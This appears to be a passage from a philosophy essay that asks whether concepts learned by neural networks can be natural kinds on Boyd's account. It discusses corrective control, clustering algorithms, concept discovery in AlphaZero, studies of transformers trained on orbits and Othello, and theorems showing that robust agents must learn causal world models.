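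There is also reason to doubt that it matters who carries out the practice. A technician could sort blood samples by the forty-measurement pattern, predict which patients will recover, and change the sorting rules when the predictions fail. If a program performed the same steps in her place, the patients would be just as likely to recover, and the pattern would predict their recovery just as well. If Boyd's account counted the technician's grouping as natural and the program's as artificial, that distinction would have nothing to do with induction, which the account was designed to explain.

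A more permissive answer is that the system's own practice is enough, provided it includes correction as well as prediction. A system that only repeated its predictions would build up nothing more than a record, as the system that projected grue a billion times did.

Reynolds's distinction between derivative and live answerability helps explain what correction requires, though his paper proposes no theory of disciplinary matrices. It asks when a language model's outputs are connected to the facts closely enough to be trusted. In the case of fever, people spent a long time comparing feeling hot with thermometer readings, checking thermometers against standards and revising their estimates of normal temperature. A model trained on their writing can inherit the effects of those corrections. Reynolds calls this *derivative answerability*. The model has *live answerability* only if a new discrepancy,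 such as a reading taken this morning, can affect what it produces now.

Even the first of these requires training data that preserves the effects of correcting claims against the thing the concept is about. A lot of text is not enough. A model trained on propaganda also inherits the effects of long revision, but the propagandists revised their claims to persuade an audience, not to match the facts.

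To correct new errors reliably, a system needs what Reynolds calls *corrective control*. It must receive the relevant facts and be able to detect a mismatch between them and its output. The check must not simply repeat the original mistake, and the mismatch must be specific enough to guide a response. The response must then improve the result in time to be useful. Reynolds applies this to a whole arrangement of models, tools and people. If a monitor correctly reports that a thermometer has drifted but the staff ignore every alert, the arrangement lacks corrective control even though the monitor works.

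During training, each error the network makes in predicting recovery leads to a correction of its internal numbers. Boyd describes a similar process in which usage converges on the causes that explain its successes. The network's correction stops when the engineers freeze the numbers and put it to use. If a new drug then changes who recovers, the network will go on predicting as before unless the hospital retrains it on the new outcomes.

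A fixed network can still, it seems, have a practice to which its concept belongs. A chemistry textbook also stays the same after printing, and its concepts still fit the causes. Reynolds accepts that a pattern can support predictions within limits even if no ongoing correction maintains it. Ongoing correction is needed to discover that a concept has stopped working and to repair the concept. For example, a system that projected grue would pass every check before 2050. If it were still open to correction, the first green emerald examined in 2050 would count against its prediction, but if its numbers were fixed, it would keep predicting blue ones indefinitely.

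The practice therefore needs a past only because fitting a concept to the world takes time. A few days of training could be enough, and nobody needs to have projected the concept before. Reynolds gives a longer history a limited role as evidence. A record of two sources of information often correcting each other is relevant if it helps predict how they will perform now, but age and agreement alone are not enough.

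The remaining answer is that people and the system must share a practice. This seems too strong a condition on being a natural kind, for the same reason that the human requirement does. But doctors would need a shared practice before they could use the blood pattern themselves. Boyd's chemists could use oxidation states because they knew which inferences the category supports. The network's concept might be excellent for predicting recovery but useless for choosing a dose, and doctors who did not know this could easily misuse it. The same grouping can therefore be a natural kind for the network's narrow task without yet being one for medicine.

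Adding a person to the process does not automatically create a joint practice. Reynolds counts a human reviewer as part of an arrangement if the reviewer sees the proposed output, can block or revise it, and has relevant evidence. A doctor who approves every prediction because it sounds plausible corrects nothing. Training a model on people's approval can make matters worse, because the model may learn to track what people like to hear.

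All this is one author's proposal, and Reynolds reports no tests on real systems, though he describes a possible one. Researchers would ask a language model some medical questions that can be answered from published guidelines and others that require a measurement from the patient. Access to documents should help mainly with the first set, and a measuring tool mainly with the second. If documents helped equally with both, that would count against his distinctions. But he concedes that a simpler theory, on which performance depends only on whether the model has the relevant information, predicts the same result. To show that they add something, his distinctions would have to predict performance on new combinations of tools and tasks better than that theory does.

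## Whether a machine-learned concept could meet the conditions

A hospital's neural network that groups patients by a pattern in forty blood measurements has a practice of its own, at least while it is in training. For its concept to pick out a natural kind on Boyd's account, the network's predictions must be causally linked to some cluster of properties in the patients (the epistemic access condition), and that link must help explain why the predictions succeed (the accommodation condition).

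### A causal link to the right cluster

Suppose the pattern marks a disease that nobody has named. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson argues that diseases are HPC kinds. The fault in the body is a mechanism that makes a disease's symptoms, biological signature, response to treatment and likely course tend to occur together. In this case, a faulty liver enzyme destroys the drug before it can work, and the same fault raises some of the forty substances in the blood and lowers others.

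When a new patient with the fault arrives, the enzyme changes the blood, the laboratory's machine measures the blood, and the measurements put the network into the internal state that leads it to predict no recovery. The network responds this way because of an earlier causal chain. Past patients with the fault took the drug and stayed ill, the network wrongly predicted that they would recover, and training changed its parameters in response to those errors. Boyd's condition concerns what people say with a term, and the nearest equivalent for a network is its predictions about the patients who put it into this state. The two causal chains explain why those predictions tend to be true.

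But a concept can be causally linked to the wrong thing. Suppose that doctors send the blood of gravely ill patients to an emergency laboratory, where the machine gives slightly high readings for several substances. A network that predicts recovery could come to respond to that machine's readings. Its predictions would often be right, because gravely ill patients often fail to recover, but the cluster of high readings would result from how the hospital handles samples.

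It can be hard to tell which property a network's internal state corresponds to. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz 2023) discusses a network that classified scenes such as airfields and hangars. Researchers found a part of the network that responded to image regions showing planes, and concluded that the network had learned the concept "airplane". Räz objects that the network may be detecting only a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

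Boyd's theory of reference offers a partial answer. Shiny tubes are evidence of an airfield because people park planes there, so planes explain the network's success even if it responds only to their appearance. But such a network would also respond to a polished pipe on a lorry, so it doesn't track planes, despite its link to them.

### Explaining the success

A state can also be linked to a mechanism yet contribute nothing to the predictions. Suppose a network is right about 80% of patients and has a state that nearly always accompanies the faulty enzyme. Engineers then hold that state at zero. If the network is still right about 80% of patients, its success came from something else, such as the patients' ages, and the accommodation condition fails. If the figure drops to 70%, the state contributed to the network's success.

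*Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, by Boge and de Regt, describes a similar experiment that Bau and colleagues ran in 2018 on a network that generates pictures. Bau's team found units whose activity correlated with the trees in pictures of churches. As they switched these units off, the trees gradually disappeared, although nobody had trained the network specifically to draw trees.

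This sort of experiment shows that a network relies on a state, but Boyd also asks why relying on it works. Removing the state that responds to the emergency laboratory's machine would lower accuracy too. If the machine explains the network's success, replacing the machine should make the predictions inaccurate. If the enzyme explains it, the predictions should stay accurate, and a treatment that repairs the enzyme should both switch the state off and let the drug work.

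### Whether training can replace evolution and science

Natural selection and scientific revision fitted people's concepts to the world by removing what predicted badly. Training also removes what predicts badly, and some evidence suggests that it can lead to the same concepts. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network. Human players and AlphaZero had reached the same concepts separately, which is easy to explain if those concepts fit the game.

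However, a network can reduce its errors without learning anything that holds beyond its training data. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on examples with random labels. The networks learned the labels perfectly, though there was no pattern to find. Networks of the same design did well on new cases when the labels were real. So whether training produces a good concept depends on the data as well as the procedure, and a low error on past cases doesn't show that the concept is good.

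Training also corrects only the errors that its designers chose to count. Boge and de Regt describe attempts to detect new physics with *autoencoders*, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. Physicists trained them on images of ordinary jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. They hoped that a network would rebuild familiar jets well and unfamiliar ones badly, so that a bad copy would be a sign of something new. This worked when the unfamiliar jets came from top quarks. In 2021 Finke and colleagues instead trained a network on top-quark jets and used it to look for ordinary ones, and it did worse than choosing at random. Top-quark jets have more structure than ordinary ones, so the network had probably learned to copy simple images, whether or not they were familiar. The physicists exposed this problem by changing the experiment, and more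 training of the same kind would not have revealed it.

Evolution has the same weakness, since it left people with a belief in essences that works for species such as rabbits but not for social groups such as castes. Scientists, by contrast, can build a new instrument, vary the conditions or decide that they were measuring the wrong thing. A network that learns from a fixed set of records can do none of this. AlphaZero could do a little more, because it chose its own moves and learned from the games that followed. Training can do much of what evolution did for people, but it can replace scientific correction only as far as the system, or someone supervising it, can try things out.

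Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often have a real but "fractured" understanding. Their representations often don't line up with the natural variables of the subject, and their competence consists of many fragments that each work in a limited area. If that is right, even a successfully trained network could have some states that meet Boyd's conditions and others that don't.

### Clustering and guarantees

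Many networks learn from examples that people have labelled. Ward (2026), in *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, argues that we shouldn't confuse this supervised classification with scientific classification. Ward's example is the dispute over male and female brains, which Ward denies are natural kinds.

A program could sort things accurately even if they barely form clusters. Suppose that brains differ in 101 features that vary independently within each sex, and that each feature takes the form more typical of a person's sex 60% of the time. A program that goes by the majority of the features will identify the sex correctly in about 98% of cases. But if half of the people are male, finding one male-typical feature raises the chance of finding another only from 50% to 52%. Even someone who knows the person's sex can predict a given feature with only 60% accuracy.

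Clustering algorithms sort data into groups without using labels. The philosopher David Watson claimed in 2023 that people discover natural kinds by using these algorithms or a very similar process. Tom Sterkenburg, also a philosopher, replied that nothing about the algorithms themselves makes them suited to this task. Mollema (2024) reconstructs the exchange in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*.

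Sterkenburg argues that the most important step comes before the algorithm starts, when someone decides how to measure the distance between two cases. Suppose there are four patients, two aged 30 and two aged 50. In each pair, one has a blood glucose level of 5 millimoles per litre and the other a level of 10. A common algorithm called *k-means* looks for groups whose members lie close to their group's average. If we set it to find two groups, it will separate the young from the old, because the ages differ by 20 and the glucose levels by only 5. American laboratories report the same glucose levels as 90 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. With those figures, the algorithm will separate the patients by glucose. Statisticians usually rescale the measurements to avoid this, but they then have to decide how much weight to give a typical difference in age relative to a typical difference in glucose.

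He also argues that clustering has no clear criteria of success, and cites a 2002 proof by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg that no clustering method can satisfy three reasonable requirements at once. The first is that changing the unit of distance should not change the groups. The second is that the method should be able to produce every possible grouping, given suitable distances. The third is that moving members of the same group closer together and different groups further apart should leave the groups as they are. For example, a method that always returns two groups violates the second requirement.

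Watson (2023), in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg’s Commentary*, answers that choices such as the distance measure are part of the algorithm. He meant only that some clustering algorithms can find some natural kinds, not that all of them do. He also proposes judging success by whether a cluster is stable and generalises to new data. Mollema thinks Sterkenburg asks too much, since an imperfect method can still help people approximate natural kinds, but also thinks Watson overestimates how well either algorithms or people identify them. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment published by the Stuttgart computing centre HLRS, suggests the more modest claim that some algorithms can construct some clusters, and that someone else has to work out whether these are kinds.

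Sterkenburg is right that there is no general guarantee, but Boyd's conditions don't require one. People have no guaranteed method for finding kinds either, and a chemist's concept can fit the causes even if she found it by luck. Sterkenburg's objection does show that an algorithm's output is weak evidence by itself. Generalisation is the more useful of Watson's two criteria. For example, the cluster in the researcher's database would be stable across new samples drawn from the same records, but it would not generalise.

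### Alien features and artifacts

People can misunderstand what a feature is even when it generalises well. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained only on adversarial images, which researchers alter to make networks misclassify them, classify ordinary photographs well. Features that predict so well cannot just be noise, though people can't recognise them. In response, Buckner (2020) asks in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* which of them are real features of things and which are artifacts of the way networks process images.

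Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor, so they can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Those contrasts are real, and a network might detect features that people miss for a similar reason. A lens flare in a photograph, however, is an artifact. We can use it to work out where the light is coming from, but its shape depends partly on the lens, and nothing in the scene has that shape.

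Buckner's most exact example comes from signal processing, where engineers approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from −1 to 1, the sum overshoots and reaches about 1.18 just after the jump. Adding more waves moves this peak closer to the jump but doesn't get rid of it. Engineers can use the peak to locate the jump very accurately, but they would be wrong by 18% if they took its height as the signal's height.

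Buckner proposes three ways to recognise artifacts in networks. Researchers could catalogue the features that networks use and find out which design choices produce them, as they did in tracing checkerboard patterns in generated images to the step size of one operation. They could also check whether networks of different designs find the same feature in the same data, although Buckner admits that they need to know which differences in design matter. Third, they could test whether they can use the feature to change something, because an artifact can predict something without giving any control over it. When Buckner cycled through a certain forest in Germany, the flickering sunlight used to give him a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. The aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but stopping it with medicine would not have changed the forest.

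An artifact can meet Boyd's conditions. Reflections inside a lens produce flares in a regular way, so lens designers can predict a lot about the flares. People go wrong when they treat a flare as an object in the scene. Boyd judges a concept together with the inferences people draw from it, and Buckner likewise thinks that whether something is an artifact depends on the purpose of the investigation. A learned concept could therefore be sound for one purpose even if the people using it are badly wrong about what it represents.

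Boge and de Regt take up Buckner's idea that some features could be real, useful and incomprehensible to people. They think networks may form physical concepts that physicists lack, and that these concepts could be scientifically productive. They compare the difference between human concepts and a network's to the difference between "green" and "grue", or between two coordinate systems. They say we would need further justification for preferring ours.

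Their best evidence from particle physics is a network that seems to have calculated a particle's mass from other measurements without being given the concept of mass. But physicists recognised this concept because they already had it. The case supports the claim that networks can form concepts without instruction. It is a reasonable guess that some of these concepts lie beyond current physics.

Boge and de Regt are mainly concerned with what would happen to scientific understanding. On de Regt's theory, scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible if, for instance, they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. A network's concept might meet Boyd's conditions and give physicists excellent predictions without fitting into any such theory.

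### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked and tried to teach them to some of the world's best chess players. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a list of numbers called a *vector*.

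AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers took positions in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched for a vector that scored the preferred continuation higher at each step, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. For example, if the preferred continuation produced the activity (3, 1, 2) and a worse one produced (1, 1, 4), the vector (1, 0, 0) would work, because it gives scores of 3 and 1. Among the vectors that worked, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, so that it would contain little irrelevant information.

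Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. This version rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. It studied some of these positions and then tried new ones. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and human grandmasters' games through the network and extracted a set of basic vectors from each. They kept a concept only if the vectors from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than the same number from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters.

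Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

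The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47% after the lessons. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance that weakened the enemy king, then pulled the bishop back to the square where the grandmaster would have put it at once. Because of this weakness, AlphaZero could give up its queen a few moves later for long-term advantage. A grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards.

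The study is small, and no grandmaster studied unrelated positions for comparison, so the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely because grandmasters look for such moves anyway. They did run the comparison on the student network, which improved much more when it studied examples of a concept than when it studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. Because the novelty filter compares games, it could also count an idea as new when grandmasters know it but hardly ever play it.

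Another study suggests that such concepts may be common. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They identified human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers but only 50–65% from its deeper ones. The deeper layers may use other concepts or store the human ones in a form that the test did not detect.

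People were able to learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, which also bears on whether these concepts are natural kinds. *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* (Franklin-Hall 2015) proposes that natural kinds are categories that serve our aims and those of a wide range of other possible agents. A concept that helps AlphaZero, its weaker predecessor and a world champion partly meets this standard, though all three have the same aim of winning at chess.

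### Kinds in games and mathematics

AlphaZero's concepts are a poor fit for Boyd's homeostatic property cluster (HPC) account. Boyd excluded clusters that hold by necessity, and whether White can force a win from a given position follows logically from the rules, so no process in the world has to maintain the pattern.

Some chess patterns do depend on causes. A castled king usually has a row of pawns in front of it and a rook nearby. The rules don't require this, but players who arrange their pieces this way tend to win, and others copy them. This is a sustaining mechanism of a sort, but it works through players' habits. AlphaZero's concepts presumably also depend on how the game is played, because a plan that is best against a strong opponent may be no better than many others against someone who moves at random. Boyd's wider 2021 view might accommodate these patterns, since it doesn't require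 a homeostatic mechanism.

Mathematical patterns don't depend on causes. The primes 5, 13, 17 and 29 each leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and each is the sum of two squares: 1 + 4, 4 + 9, 1 + 16 and 4 + 25. Someone who concluded from these four that all such primes are sums of two squares would be right. But in 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every whole number n greater than 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The first exception is n = 906,150,257. A proof explains why a mathematical pattern holds and how far it extends, as knowledge of a mechanism does for a pattern in medicine.

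The AlphaZero study is therefore good evidence that training can produce useful concepts with no history of human use, but weak evidence that training can find the causes behind a cluster. Chess players also know the rules their patterns depend on, so if a tournament banned castling, they could work out which concepts to doubt. Doctors using the blood pattern would have no such rules, and they could not check the network's predictions against a stronger player's choices, so they would have to wait and see which patients recovered.

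## Whether successful prediction shows that a mechanism is tracked

Suppose the doctors wait, and the network turns out to be right about 99 of the next 100 patients. One might naturally conclude that its concept *tracks* the mechanism behind the pattern, because a concept could hardly predict so well otherwise. A concept tracks a mechanism if whether it applies depends on whether the mechanism is operating, even when the usual outward signs mislead. If the mechanism is a faulty enzyme, the network should still pick out patients with the fault when another illness hides part of the fault's effect on their blood.

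The "no miracles" argument for scientific realism is an inference from a theory's success to its approximate truth. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* extends the argument to machine-learning systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and concludes that if the argument is sound for science, it is also sound for AI.

Even if it is, the doctors need more than approximate truth. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This is very nearly true and predicts extremely well, but it doesn't explain why planets move that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also explains much else. A learned concept could likewise capture a pattern but miss the mechanism that sustains it. Several recent experiments test for this by training networks on orbits, where the researchers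 already know the mechanism.

### A model that predicts orbits

For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had a star and up to ten planets that obeyed Newton's laws. The network received only positions, a week apart in half of the systems and six months apart in the rest, and learned to predict the next one.

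On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because a planet usually doesn't move far between observations. Predicting that it will stay where it is gives a squared error about 650 times smaller than predicting its average position. But the transformer's error was about 6,000 times smaller still, and even 100 steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller than if the planet were assumed not to have moved.

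Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics by looking at how it learned new things. The generalisations that a learner tends to make from a few cases are its *inductive bias*, so they call their test an *inductive bias probe*. In one of their simpler examples, a walker moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The model receives only lists of moves. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right" both leave the walker at position 2, while "right, right" leaves it at position 3.

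1. The researchers choose a candidate for what the model has learned, which they call the *state*. Here it is the walker's position.
2. They give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small dataset of 100 lists of moves with the label of the final position.
3. They *fine-tune* a copy of the model on this dataset, which means training it a little further, and record the labels it predicts for other lists.
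4. They do this 100 times, with new random labels and a fresh copy of the model each time.
5. They check how often two lists that end in the same position get the same label, and how often two lists that end in different positions get different ones.

A model that had learned the position would treat "right, right, left" and "stay, right" alike, whatever the labels were. In Goodman's terms, the researchers invent a predicate, supply a few instances and see which hypothesis the model projects.

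The transformer's first choice for the walker's next move was always legal. But it scored only 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, on scales where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same problem.

The state of an orbit consisted of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers replaced the random labels with simple numerical functions of the state, and compared the fine-tuned copies with a model that had direct access to the state. The transformer often made different predictions for orbits in very similar states, and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

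### The force test

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the gravitational force between a star and a planet in simulated systems. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They then ran *symbolic regression*, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of the transformer's predictions.

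The search found a different formula for each of the five samples, and none was close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not include distance. For comparison, the researchers used a very simple method that had access to the true state and based each prediction on the two most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples. A learner that grouped cases by the right state could therefore do the task.

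All five samples came from one fine-tuned model. Its predictions more likely followed no simple law than five different laws of gravity, so the search probably fitted each formula to the irregularities of its sample. This still supports the researchers' conclusion that the model relied on piecemeal rules of thumb.

One possible objection to the test is that the model could not have learned the planets' masses from their positions. A planet's orbit around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, because gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but that planet is also harder to move. To help answer this objection, the researchers included two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, after which only the distance varied within a system. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body's mass affects both bodies'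 motion. That model's predictions gave a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which falls with distance but is still not Newton's law.

### Legal moves in Othello

The same researchers found a clue that a model may instead learn which next moves are legal. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on 64 squares. A transformer trained on millions of lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it got squares wrong, and the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the right one. On the probe, the transformer scored 0.63 for telling apart boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for boards with the same ones.

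The transformer did have some information about the board. With pretraining on the lists of moves, it learned to judge which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% without it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, also cite an earlier experiment in which researchers found a representation of the board inside an Othello network. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match. A network can therefore contain much information about the state without using it to generalise when it learns something new.

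### Kepler's model and Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit transformer's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word. Each word was initially represented by a random list of numbers, so the lists for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones. The model had to learn from the data which places were close together.

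The trained model had learned the coordinates only roughly. The best match Liu and colleagues could find between its lists and the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and in the model's version of space, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the model had little chance of learning a force that depends on distance.

The researchers therefore added an inductive bias towards spatial smoothness, either by using fewer intervals or by giving the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. In a simpler experiment with one-dimensional waves, their results imply that a model with ten times as many intervals needs about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Lengthening the list of numbers for each interval hardly helped once the list passed a small size.

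Using ordinary numbers caused a new problem. The model makes long forecasts by treating each prediction as an observation, so small errors build up, and simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. They call this second bias *stability*. With the right amount of noise, the model made better forecasts than the best version that used intervals.

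Even with both changes, the model did not become Newtonian. Like Kepler, it seemed to fit a curve to the planet's past path and continue along it. It could look back at up to 100 positions, and the researchers found that its internal activity encoded the dimensions and orientation of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly.

The third bias was *temporal locality*. In Newtonian mechanics, the two most recent positions are enough to predict the next one if the time between them, Δt, is short:

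next position ≈ current position + (current − previous) + acceleration × Δt²

The middle term continues the planet's current motion, and the last adds the effect of gravity. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. If its last two positions were (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0), continuing its motion would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity pulls it back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

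When Liu and colleagues let the model look back at only two positions, its internal activity encoded the force much more precisely:

| Positions the model could use | Fit to the ellipse (R²) | Fit to the force (R²) | Error in long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 | lower |

Between these extremes, the models became steadily more Keplerian as the number of positions increased.

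The last column is a serious problem for the argument from success. The Keplerian model predicted better, probably because an error in one position matters less when the curve is based on a hundred positions. Someone who judged the two models by their forecasts would choose the one that encoded the force less accurately.

The difference would matter if, for example, a collision knocked a planet into a new orbit. A model that works from forces could predict the new path after two new positions, while one that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions would make errors for some time because it would still be using positions from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian models would do better in unfamiliar situations, but did not test this. Their star also had the same mass in every simulation, so nothing in the training required even the Newtonian model to learn how a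 heavier star would affect an orbit.

The researchers' evidence that the model was Newtonian also differs in kind from the force test. They used *linear probes*, which test whether a known quantity can be read out simply from a network's activity. A probe can show that the model represents the force, but not that it would use the force to generalise. The researchers also knew what to look for, and they chose the restriction to two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law. Nobody could choose the right restriction this way for a blood pattern whose mechanism is unknown.

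In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) followed up both studies with new transformers that received positions as separate words. One change, giving the model information about how the star and the planet were moving relative to each other, reduced its average squared forecasting error from 0.20 to 0.06. But the planet's angular momentum, which measures its rotation around the star, should stay constant, and its average drift in the forecasts rose from 0.45 to 0.61.

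They also fine-tuned their models to predict the direction of the force, using 25 known forces per orbit. A perfect match would score 1, and random directions would average 0. An ordinary transformer scored 0.34, and the best version, which had extra training on how its internal representation of a planet should change over time, scored 0.54. This is still poor, given that gravity always points from the planet to the star.

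### What robust agents must have learned

Success is better evidence of a causal model if it continues when conditions change. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which people use it. Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that performs well under enough of these shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

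The theorem applies to an agent, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, that makes a decision based on observations and gets a score that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment consists of variables that affect one another, including every common cause, and the agent's decision does not change them. The best decision must also depend on what the environment is like, since otherwise an agent could succeed by always doing the same thing.

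The most demanding premise is that the agent does nearly as well as possible after each of a large set of interventions on the environment's variables, including variables it can't observe. For example, someone might fix a variable at some value, shift it by a constant amount, or choose between several interventions at random. The agent may know which change has occurred, but it can't retrain afterwards. If its average score is always close to the best possible, its decisions are enough to work out approximately which variables cause which, and how strongly, for everything that affects the score. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, because in rare cases a variable's influence on the average score cancels out exactly.

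*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why we might expect robust agents to learn a causal model. To keep control of an outcome when its direct causes change, an agent needs to know how those causes affect the outcome. To cope with changes further back in the causal chain, it needs to know the causes of those causes, and so on.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decisions change. In a simplified medical version, a perfectly competent agent has to bet on whether a patient will recover. We tell it that, with probability *q*, a second drug has cured the patient for certain, and that otherwise someone has made the patient's enzyme faulty. The agent bets against recovery when *q* is small, and switches once *q* passes 0.375. Recovery must be exactly as likely as not at that point, so if *b* is the chance of recovery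 with a faulty enzyme:

0.375 + 0.625 × *b* = 0.5, so *b* = 0.2

Similar questions about patients with a repaired enzyme might put their chance of recovery at 0.8, which would show that the enzyme affects recovery. The agent could not always switch at the right points unless its way of deciding somehow contained both figures.

The theorem's premise about performance requires the agent to do well in many cases, and success under training conditions covers only one of them, the case in which nobody has intervened. Richens and Everitt point out that the training data can fit either direction of causation between two variables, as the records fit both the chain of four properties and its reverse.

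The orbit transformer does not contradict the theorem either. Its test systems were new, but they came from the same simulation with the same settings. To meet the theorem's premise, its predictions would have had to stay accurate after interventions such as doubling the star's mass, stopping a planet in its path or changing the strength of gravity. Wang and Priye (2026) warn in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* that learned models may use the law they were trained on to predict what happens under a changed law. The theorem implies that a system without a causal model will do badly after some intervention, but it does not imply that anyone has tried that intervention.

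This makes the theorem less useful to the doctors. They can't intervene on every variable in a patient's body, and if they could, they would learn much of the causal structure by watching the patients. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still have some causal knowledge, though less than a full model. Their result also concerns the agent's decisions as a whole, so the doctors couldn't use it to determine whether the internal state they had labelled "the blood pattern" was the part that tracked the enzyme.

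### Many goals in one environment

Most agents also change their surroundings, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the theorem to them in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead vary the goals and keep the environment fixed. They assume that there are finitely many situations, that the agent can fully observe its situation and reach any situation from any other, and that an action taken in a given situation always has the same chances of leading to each result. The agent must pursue goals of up to *n* steps with a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

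Anyone who can observe how such an agent chooses between goals can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action leads from one situation to another. The error is at most:

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. So an agent that can carry out long plans must have accurate information about what its actions do. But the researchers proved that an agent could be perfect at goals that concern only the immediate result of its next action even if nobody could work out any of these probabilities from its choices.

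This theorem applies more naturally to AI agents than to a network that only makes predictions. But a world model, in the theorem's sense, is a set of probabilities for what happens next, and the orbit transformer predicted the next position extremely well without giving sensible forces. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could succeed at every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They add that their theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

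*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi 2026) later relaxed some of the assumptions by requiring the agent to do well only on average and allowing it to act partly at random. An agent that can't observe everything must still track the differences its tasks depend on. But Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. This fits the Othello results, since a model that only has to name a legal move can give the same answer for two boards with the same legal moves.

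### Larger models

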